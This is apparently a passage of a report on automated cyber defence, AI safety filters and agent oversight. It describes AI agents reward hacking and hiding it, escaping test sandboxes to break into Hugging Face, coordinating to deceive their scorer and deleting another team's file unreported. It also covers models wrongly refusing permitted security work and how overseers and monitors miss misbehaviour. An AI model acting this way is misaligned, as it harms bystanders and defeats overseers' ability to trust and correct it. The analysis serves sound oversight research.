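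This is a strong argument against buying an AI system to read alerts while leaving everything else unchanged, but not against automation. Hutchins recommends that ordinary software immediately disconnect a computer and lock its user's account when it detects an attempt to steal passwords, because such alerts are rarely false and staff can easily reverse the action. A person may lose a few hours' work, but a company-wide ransomware attack would do far more harm.

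The same false alarm could occur on thousands of computers at once, perhaps because of a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, and the software would then disconnect the whole company. Limiting how many computers it can isolate in an hour would contain the damage, but a fast worm could infect more computers than the software is allowed to isolate. The limit therefore works best in a network that already restricts how far an attack can spread.

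The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with Hutchins's advice but disputes the evidence behind it. Hutchins treats the breakout times in a CrowdStrike report as reliable but gives little weight to the same report's claim that attacks by AI-using attackers rose 89%. Hutchins also says, from experience investigating criminals' systems, that few attackers use generative AI, a claim outsiders cannot check. The post cites a June 2026 case in which researchers published the logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who had used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies.

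Hutchins's cost comparison has also dated quickly. It relies on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and says criminals could hire people for less. But success rates were still rising as the testers let the model do more work, newer models are stronger, and the amateur in Addis Ababa needed only a consumer subscription.

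These objections weaken Hutchins's claim that AI attacks are rare, but they leave the case for prevention mostly intact. If anything, having fewer passwords to steal is more useful when attackers are faster. In *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), Steve Wallin of IBM similarly argues that the speed of AI-assisted attacks makes preventive security and recovery plans more urgent.

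Patching is the form of prevention that has to be done in a race with attackers, because a company can't install a patch for a flaw that nobody has found yet. Once the patch exists, the company must either test it while attackers study it or install it right away and risk an outage. Dividing up the network, which can be done months before an attack, makes that choice easier. An attacker who gets through an unpatched flaw can't go far, so the company has time to try the patch on a few machines first.

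## Hacking contests between machines

Companies seldom publish how often their patches slow or break the programs they protect, but two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provide some figures. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven automatic systems spent nine hours attacking one another's programs and patching their own. Five finished with fewer points than a system that did nothing would probably have earned. Nine years later, the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used language models to find and patch flaws in real software. They worked quickly, but when researchers tried similar AI tools on the same flaws, many of the resulting patches were wrong even though they passed every automatic check.

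### The rules in 2016

The seven systems started with identical copies of small network services, in which the organisers had planted flaws. The final ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes each, and people could not intervene. The organisers introduced and withdrew 82 services during the final. In any round, a system could submit a patch for its own copy of a service or an attack on a rival's copy. The organisers' computers ran the attacks and also sent ordinary requests to check that each service still worked. Systems could download their rivals' patches and look for remaining flaws.

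Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. In each round, each service earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two grades, one for how many functional tests the service passed and one for how much extra time, memory and file space it used. The first 5% of extra time or memory did not lower the second grade. Security was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the service in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of its six rivals that the system successfully attacked.

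Because the factors multiply, a perfectly secure service that doesn't work earns nothing. A patch that blocks an attack but cuts availability to 0.5 earns 100 points, the same as the unpatched service would earn under attack.

Installing a patch also took the service offline for a round, during which it scored zero. The organisers wanted to imitate real businesses, where downtime is expensive, and to give rivals time to study the patch.

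### When to leave a flaw alone

If a service is earning 200 points a round and nobody has attacked it yet, a system with a perfect patch ready would lose 200 points by patching it now. This ignores any points the system could earn by attacking others.

The system could instead wait for an attack. If it needs two rounds to notice the attack and respond, it loses 100 points in each of them and then 200 while the patch goes in, or 400 in total. But it loses nothing if no attack comes. With a probability p of an attack, waiting is cheaper on average when

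400·p < 200

which means when p is below 50%. In the final, the competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, or 24%. At that rate, waiting costs an average of 98 points per service and patching immediately costs 200. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching only after an attack would have scored higher. The inspection game has the same logic, since checking is not worth its cost when attacks are rare.

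An imperfect patch makes waiting even more attractive. If the patch lowers availability to 0.9, an unattacked service loses another 20 points in every later round. After ten rounds, it has lost as many points to the slowdown as to the downtime.

The 24% could be too low, because an attack that arrived after every rival had patched would not count. But one team generally patched a service only after an attack on it had succeeded, so most working attacks probably had at least one unpatched target.

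### An idle system in third place

A security specialist, fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used the official round-by-round data to calculate what a system that did nothing would have scored:

| System | Points | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Idle system (hypothetical) | 258,500 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
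| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

The idle system does well because successful attacks were rare. If each service is counted once for every round it was in play, fuzyll's figures imply that attackers would have beaten the idle system in only 259 of 1,422 cases, or 18%. This may somewhat understate its losses, since an attack that failed against patched rivals might have worked against it.

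*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) treats this result as a warning that a single security score can encourage bad security. According to fuzyll, the rules were sound and the systems were immature. Both explanations are partly right. Under the same rules, idle defenders would have fared badly against stronger attackers, but against the attackers that actually competed, the rules rewarded leaving flaws in place.

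Mayhem, which won the $2 million first prize, tested its patches before deciding whether to use them. Brumley, who runs ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem, describes the process in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). When Mayhem received a program, it generated tests that recorded how the original behaved. It then prepared several candidate patches, some that made the whole program harder to attack and others that fixed a particular flaw, and ran the tests on each patched version to measure what the patch broke or slowed. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack on it.

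By fuzyll's figures, Mayhem earned about 11,700 points more than an idle system in the first 30 rounds and about 160 fewer in the other 66. It had practically stopped working by the last 30 or so rounds because data were taking too long to reach it, but it still won. The result is only moderate evidence for its patching rule, because much of the early lead came from successful attacks. Mayhem repeatedly scored more than 3,000 points in a round, which it could not have done by only defending its 15 services.

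### Patches that hurt their owners

Mechanical Phish is the clearest example of good security with a poor score. Its builders, Team Shellphish, report in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that it made more successful attacks than any other system and that rivals broke into fewer of its services than anyone else's. Yet it finished below the idle system. The team had found its own measurements of slowdown too unreliable, so Mechanical Phish did not test its patches for speed during the final and relied on the organisers' feedback, which came only after a patch was in place.

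In rounds 40 to 42, Mechanical Phish scored about 4,900 points fewer than an idle system would have, more than its entire deficit. Some of its services must have been offline, broken or very slow in round 40, when it earned 1,048 points. If all 15 services had been working, they would have earned 1,500 points even if rivals had broken into every one.

Price and colleagues found that at least two teams had seriously slowed their own services with flawed patches. One system kept patches that had reduced availability to zero, apparently because its developers had removed the code for responding to poor availability at the last minute. Another went back to the original program whenever availability was poor. This was sensible, but the services shared a machine, and when one used too much processing time and slowed the others, the system sometimes removed patches that had been working perfectly.

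Those neighbouring services are the closest thing to bystanders in the contest. Network filters, which block incoming traffic that looks like an attack, could harm them in the same way, because a filter protecting one service could slow others. Teams couldn't measure this effect beforehand, and all but two avoided filters.

A team could get a good availability score even if its defences used a lot of memory or processing time. Many of the services were so small that even a modest patch would have looked like a large increase in resource use, so the organisers had padded them with unnecessary data and calculations. Some teams deleted this padding and added general defences in its place. Their patched programs could then use less memory or time than the originals.

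Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident, but this is limited reassurance because hardly anyone seems to have examined rivals' patches closely. Team Shellphish ran only quick checks on them, since they could contain traps meant to crash or slow its analysis tools, and it knew of no team that did more.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

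The second contest was closer to ordinary software maintenance. Seven finalists, chosen from 42 entrants, worked on real open-source programs written in C and Java, including web, document and medical software. They didn't attack each other. Their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the seven systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Someone who installed just one system should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws.

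The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them, all in Java programs. *SoK*, a later joint study by organisers and finalists (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports higher totals of 25 found and 12 patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be patching a flaw, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that it could also be proving that a flaw existed, assessing a report of one, or matching a proof to a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws, which comes to about $6,600 per patched flaw. A single system might patch a flaw for much less, since that figure includes seven teams paying to do much of the same work, but $152 is too low to budget for a patch.

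### How the organisers checked patches

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch could earn up to 6 points, compared with 2 for proving that a flaw existed, and both lost value the longer a team took. The organisers applied each patch to the original code, built the program and ran all the functional tests they had, including some written for the contest. After the deadline, they tested the patch against every input that any team or organiser had used to trigger the flaw, and it had to stop all of them. Reviewers then examined the patches for quality. The rules banned fixes that only hid a problem, such as preventing a program from releasing the same memory twice by never letting it release memory.

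A patch that failed the functional tests earned nothing but carried no further penalty, because programmers normally revise their work after a failed test. Other bad patches lowered a team's accuracy, r, the share of its submissions on a task that were good. DARPA multiplied the team's score for the task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team lost only about 6% of its score if half its submissions were bad. Even so, the penalty moved Theori, a security company, from second place to third, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Only 32% of its system's patches were accepted, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks.

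### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

To find out how much automatic checks miss, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two AI coding agents after the contest: Anthropic's Claude Code and the winning team's simple patching agent, MultiRetrieval. For each flaw, the agents received an input that triggered it and the resulting error report. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check.

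| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Of these, flaws where experts found the patches wrong | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Flaws correctly patched | 33 | 31 |

Some of the wrong patches fixed only part of the flaw, while others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. In an image library, one patch produced the wrong colours along edges because it mishandled neighbouring pixels that the correct colour depends on. Another patch, to a program that unpacks archives, changed links that gave a file's location relative to the link into full addresses, so the links could break if someone later moved the unpacked folder. The functional tests covered neither case.

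Claude Code and MultiRetrieval made these mistakes with models from around February 2025, which the researchers chose because the answers could not have been in their training data. Models have improved greatly since then, so the error rates are probably lower now. The weakness in the checks remains, because a test can't detect a change in behaviour that it doesn't cover.

The contest's most accurate systems did better than the two agents. Zhang and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 16 to 21% for the two highest-scoring teams. All the patches from Shellphish's new system were acceptable, but it submitted relatively few and filtered them strictly. Among other checks, it ran each patched program on varied inputs for five minutes to see whether it still crashed, a small delay for a patch that takes 45 minutes to produce. The more accurate systems generally used extra checks like this,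 tested patches against several inputs that triggered the bug, or had a language model criticise the patch before submission.

### Costs the organisers did not count

Nobody outside either contest depended on the software. In 2016 the organisers' test requests stood in for customers, so a team lost no points if its patch broke something the tests didn't cover. A team lost 200 points when a service was offline for five minutes, whatever the service did. In a hospital, five minutes without patient records would do far more harm than five minutes without the staff newsletter.

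Successful attacks also did unusually little lasting harm in the contest. A service that lost 100 points to an attack could earn full marks in the next round, whereas a company can't make stolen records secret again. This difference could reverse the advice to wait. In the earlier example, with attacks on 24% of services, patching immediately becomes the better choice if a service loses more than 310 points, instead of 100, for each round under attack. The contest shows that a defence can do more harm than it prevents, but a real company has to work out its own break-even point, and its users may prefer a different one.

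Mistakes were also easier to undo. A system could replace a bad patch within a few rounds, while many of the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage needed manual repair.

Scores in the 2025 contest did not depend on downtime or slowdown, though DARPA considered giving special recognition to patches that hardly slowed the software. The organisers tested each patch by itself on the original code, so a maintainer who accepted several at once would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

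DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, and it tracked how they worked with its maintainers. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even a wrong patch that never reaches users takes up the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, because somebody has to read it closely enough to reject it.

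## AI systems checked by other AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused, apparently because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that the company had to switch to a less restricted model, which delayed its response.

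Hugging Face was a bystander in two contests that AI companies now run continuously: filters screening what people ask of a model, and overseers watching what AI agents do.

| | Filters | Overseers of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A person seeking help with, say, a biological weapon | An AI agent that takes a forbidden action or fakes its results |
| Defender | The company that runs the model | The company that runs the agent |
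| Bystander | A researcher whose legitimate request the filter refuses | Anyone whose files or computers the agent damages, and users whose harmless tasks the overseer stops |

An agent counts as an attacker if it scores better on its task by doing something that its operator would have stopped.

### Filters on what people ask

Anthropic has published the most detail about its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of the same name, which is named after its "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The researchers used the list to generate large numbers of artificial requests and answers, then trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

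On real traffic, this version refused 0.38% of requests and added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing. It starts with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal numbers as it writes. The model already produces these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computing. The most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges go to a separate classifier, which scores the request and answer together. The filter then combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

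Out of a million requests, the system checks about 55,000 a second time and refuses 500. A false alarm from the probe usually uses a little extra computing without the user noticing.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a break is serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

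| Version | Computing cost, compared with the old design | Serious breaks found | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

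The clearest gain is that the final version adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model, down from 23% with the old design.

The redesign's effect on honest users is less clear. Refusals fell from 3,800 per million to 500, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 730. Most of the fall therefore came from something other than the redesign, perhaps a different threshold for blocking or different traffic. The final version also refuses more requests than the two before it, so some of the reduction in computing may have made the system worse for users.

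The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four serious breaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version. Expert testers outside the paid programme did this with the version before it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

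### Who gets the 500 refusals?

The published rate combines correct refusals of attackers with mistaken refusals of everyone else, but attackers are probably rare. If 20 requests in a million come from people seeking weapons and the filter stops them all, the other 480 of the 500 refusals are false positives, or 96%.

These refusals fall unevenly, because someone planning a holiday will almost never trigger a weapons filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry, and all 480 wrongful refusals were among them, nearly 5% of those requests would be wrongly refused. A scientist who sends 30 such requests a day would have one or two refused. These shares are invented, and the real ones do not seem to be public.

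A check takes few resources compared with one in the inspection game, and the attacker loses very little when an attempt fails, since the attacker can usually reword the request and try again. With no penalty (p = 0), the formula q = g/(g + p) gives a checking rate of 100%, which matches what the filter does. The steady harm then depends only on how often a check goes wrong. Checking also cannot deter attackers who lose nothing by failing, so the filter has to stop each attempt.

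Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that 4,508 people tried to get past the safeguards of 26 models in a public contest in November 2026. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If every attempt had the same independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. But the contest suggests that success depends heavily on the person. Contestants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, yet about three-quarters never broke anything. Some of those may have given up early, but a small group evidently knew what worked.

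Companies are automating the search for weaknesses in their own AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a largely automated internal method that finds weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. The method should shorten the time between finding a weakness and fixing it, though attackers with capable models can automate their work too.

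### Security researchers turned away

The clearest complaints about wrongful refusals in 2026 come from people who defend computers. In November a product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in a project they were building. According to the engineer's own account, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

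Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November, allowed the work because it permits security testing on systems that the user owns or operates. Under the policy, a block is not in itself a violation, so no one should lose an account over one refusal. But a filter that processes only the conversation cannot reliably determine who owns the software.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the same problem among professionals. In it, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains why AI refusals to reproduce an attack are so damaging. A suspected flaw may be unreachable or matter only in a rare configuration, and it is almost impossible to find out without trying to exploit it. Researchers also need a working attack to confirm that a patch stops it.

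Verified specialists can get models that refuse less through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Techtipsy objects that applicants to Anthropic's programme must wait several working days, show an identity card or passport, and give up any special arrangement that limits how long Anthropic keeps their data. Approval is not certain. Strict checks make sense, because a verified account would be valuable to a criminal. But researchers told InternetUA that even after verification, the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

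An exemption that takes days does not help a company that applies during an attack. The average attacker in CrowdStrike's figures needed 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer. Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. Bianco, of Cisco's security research group Talos, points out that most organisations lack this expertise, and recommends that security teams record how often their model refuses and keep a fallback ready.

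Bianco also argues that filters now slow defenders while attackers use open-weight models, which have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability with the leading models. If this is right, a filter on a leading model prevents less harm than it used to, because a criminal gains little by getting past it, but it hinders honest users as much as before. The filters are easier to justify for abilities that the open models still lack.

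All this evidence comes from individual accounts, mostly by people whose work the filters interrupt. It shows that wrongful refusals happen and can matter in an emergency, but not how common they are. Anthropic's rate of 500 per million applies to its weapons filter, not its cyber filters. There is even less evidence about biologists, the people most likely to trigger a filter against biological weapons. They may get few refusals, or they may complain about them less publicly.

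### How often agents cheat

An AI agent cheats by reward hacking when it gets a good score, or appears to finish a task, without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan tests for this with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, including workplaces, and runs each variant five times. The table shows the share of runs in which agents cheated, with figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

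| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team, which had no part in the task, was still using, and finished without reporting this.

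Small differences in the table mean little, because a model that cheats in one of five runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, scores 0.8%. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests have found much more cheating. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five frontier models tested cheated at least some of the time. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the rates as minimum estimates because that model may have missed some cases.

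The amount of cheating found depends heavily on how closely someone checks. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. NIST counted all logs while Kouremetis counted only successful runs, which explains part of the difference but not a hundredfold gap.

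Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But some of the warnings made four models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test. The models changed their behaviour simply because they had read different instructions, whereas spammers learn from earlier attempts.

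Tests can also harm people who are not part of them. Before the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In each case the developers had deliberately removed safeguards for the test, so the incidents do not show how often customers' agents do such things.

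OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The system was not running at the time. The claim is believable because the agents wrote so much, but it comes from the company responsible, and nobody can test it on the original event.

### Rating overseers like chess players

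Companies would like to use AI models they trust to check newer and stronger ones. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimates how well this might work by borrowing the Elo system, which rates chess players. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

A gap of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 9%. A gap of 200 gives 24%, and equal players score 50% each.

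Engels treats oversight as a game between the overseer and the model it checks. Each has one rating for general ability and another for the specific game. As general ability rises, the game rating stays flat at first because the model is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. So a 400-point gap in general ability can be decisive in one game and almost irrelevant in another.

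The study then considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker for the next, and so on. Engels estimates the chance that this succeeds across a gap of 400 points in four games:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which models argue for opposing answers before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents | 13.5% |
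| Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Three of the four results are close to the 9% that a chess player would expect with the same handicap. The chances of successful oversight fall further when the overseen model is stronger.

A long chain of small steps is not always safer than one big step, because every step has to succeed and their chances of success are multiplied together. The table gives a rough calculation, simpler than Engels's model, for a 400-point gap divided into equal steps, first with no advantage for the overseer and then with a 400-point advantage, perhaps because it can see information that the other model can't.

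| Steps | Gap at each step | Success, no advantage | Success, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 0.1% | 37% |

Unless the overseer has an advantage, every extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed, since even an overseer of nearly equal strength loses about half the time. When it does have one, two steps are better than one, but eight are worse. A developer would therefore do better to strengthen the overseer's position than to add steps.

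These games are very different from an agent working on a company's computers for a day. The study dates from April 2025, and its percentages should not be read as the catch rates of today's overseers. A real overseer may also have many chances to catch an agent. If it catches 10% of forbidden actions and an agent takes 30, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one, assuming that its misses are independent. There is good reason to doubt that assumption.

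### Similar models make similar mistakes

Suppose an agent and its overseer each get 10% of a set of questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overseer will also be wrong on a tenth of the agent's mistakes and can catch the rest. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it will catch none.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of this overlap. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. A simplified version is

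similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

In the example, unrelated models would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If the two models are instead both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, and they must both be wrong on 5%. The overseer then shares half of the agent's mistakes, five times as many as it would by chance, even though its own accuracy is the same.

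The researchers found that a language model grading other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A buyer who replaces an overseer with a more accurate one might therefore gain less than expected, because the new overseer's remaining mistakes are ones the agent also makes.

An overseer from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, models from three companies usually sold on the same false headline. Using a different kind of check looks more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, although all had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two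 classifiers.

The evidence on similarity comes from wrong answers, but an agent can delete somebody's files without making a factual mistake. An overseer may recognise an action as forbidden even if it would have done the same in the agent's place. Researchers still need to measure how often overseers miss the forbidden actions that similar agents tend to take.

### Reading what a model writes and what it computes

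Many overseers read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. This is useful because agents often explain their cheating there. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns in writing about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

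But newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes low cheating rates less reassuring, because the models that cheat least in tests may also be among the hardest to monitor.

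The alternative is to look at the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI's newer monitoring checks this activity for every word or part of a word the model produces and sends worrying cases for closer investigation, according to *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what goes on inside models, has built tools that translate internal activity into text. Monitors based on these tools already run in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

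It is sensible to use a new and imperfect monitor alongside an overseer that reads text. If the two make different mistakes, the monitor can catch some of what the overseer misses, even if nobody would rely on the monitor alone. How much it catches is unclear. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

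### Are these contests stable?

The contest over filters is a little like email filtering, with changing tactics and a small, continuing share of wrongful refusals. One wrongful refusal does not cause another, so there is no obvious way for a cascade to start. But nobody has tested the same filter against comparable attackers for long enough to show that its failure rate is steady. Each new model also has new abilities that need safeguards. Bianco says safeguards are tightening as models become better at hacking. If so, the ongoing harm to security researchers would grow with each release even if attackers changed nothing.

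An equilibrium may not be the right thing to look for with agents. A spammer sees which messages get through and adjusts the next batch, whereas an agent usually starts each task with no memory of the overseer's last decision. Its behavior changes mainly when the developer trains a new model. The developer often supplies the overseer too, so one company can influence both sides of the contest, which no email provider can do.

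Developers can therefore train the attacker to attack less, which they can't do in the other contests. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lower rates leave an overseer less to catch, but these large drops may overstate the improvement, because training a model against an overseer can teach it to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

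Harm to bystanders can increase even as agents cheat less often. If agents cheat half as often per task but do five times as many tasks, there will be two and a half times as many incidents. AISI adds that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage, so harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

Overseers also do steady harm by stopping harmless work. An agent may take thousands of actions in a long task, and the overseer could wrongly stop any of them. If it wrongly stops one harmless action in 2,000, which is the refusal rate of Anthropic's weapons filter, a task of 2,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful stop. A rate that is barely noticeable in conversation would interrupt most long tasks, and the operator would be tempted to make the overseer more lenient.

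Companies that run overseers know how often the overseers stop an agent, and could check a sample to estimate how many of those stops were mistakes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular public figures on how well a company can oversee its agents and intervene in their actions. It also describes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. To show who is harmed by overseers' mistakes, the figures would have to include the harmless tasks that overseers stopped and the damage to outsiders that they missed.

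## Whether circuit breakers would work for AI oversight

A circuit breaker for AI would pause a whole agent, or every agent in a marketplace, when some measure of their activity crossed a threshold. A mistaken pause could therefore disrupt more than an overseer wrongly stopping one action, which interrupts only one task. Several groups have proposed such breakers since 2025, usually with stock markets as their model. (A 2024 method of training models to avoid harmful answers has the same name but doesn't involve pauses.) The idea transfers best to agents that a single company runs for itself, and worst to network defence and war, where pausing one side leaves the other free to act.

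### The proposals

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish limits a company can put on its own agents from halts that need many companies to cooperate. For a single agent, or a group working on one job, they recommend hard limits on how fast it acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses its tools. For a shared system, they recommend slowing agents down first and pausing everything only if that fails. They acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to set.

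*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three layers of control for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. AI overseers watch the transactions and enforce simple rules. When they flag a problem, a second automated system can freeze the agent or hold the transaction while it collects evidence, and people review only the hardest cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, suggests that a halt might be triggered by a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of some resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The most drastic response would pause all non-essential agent activity until someone had identified and contained the problem.

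In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an American army officer and two academics propose that treaties require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. If a conflict escalated too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

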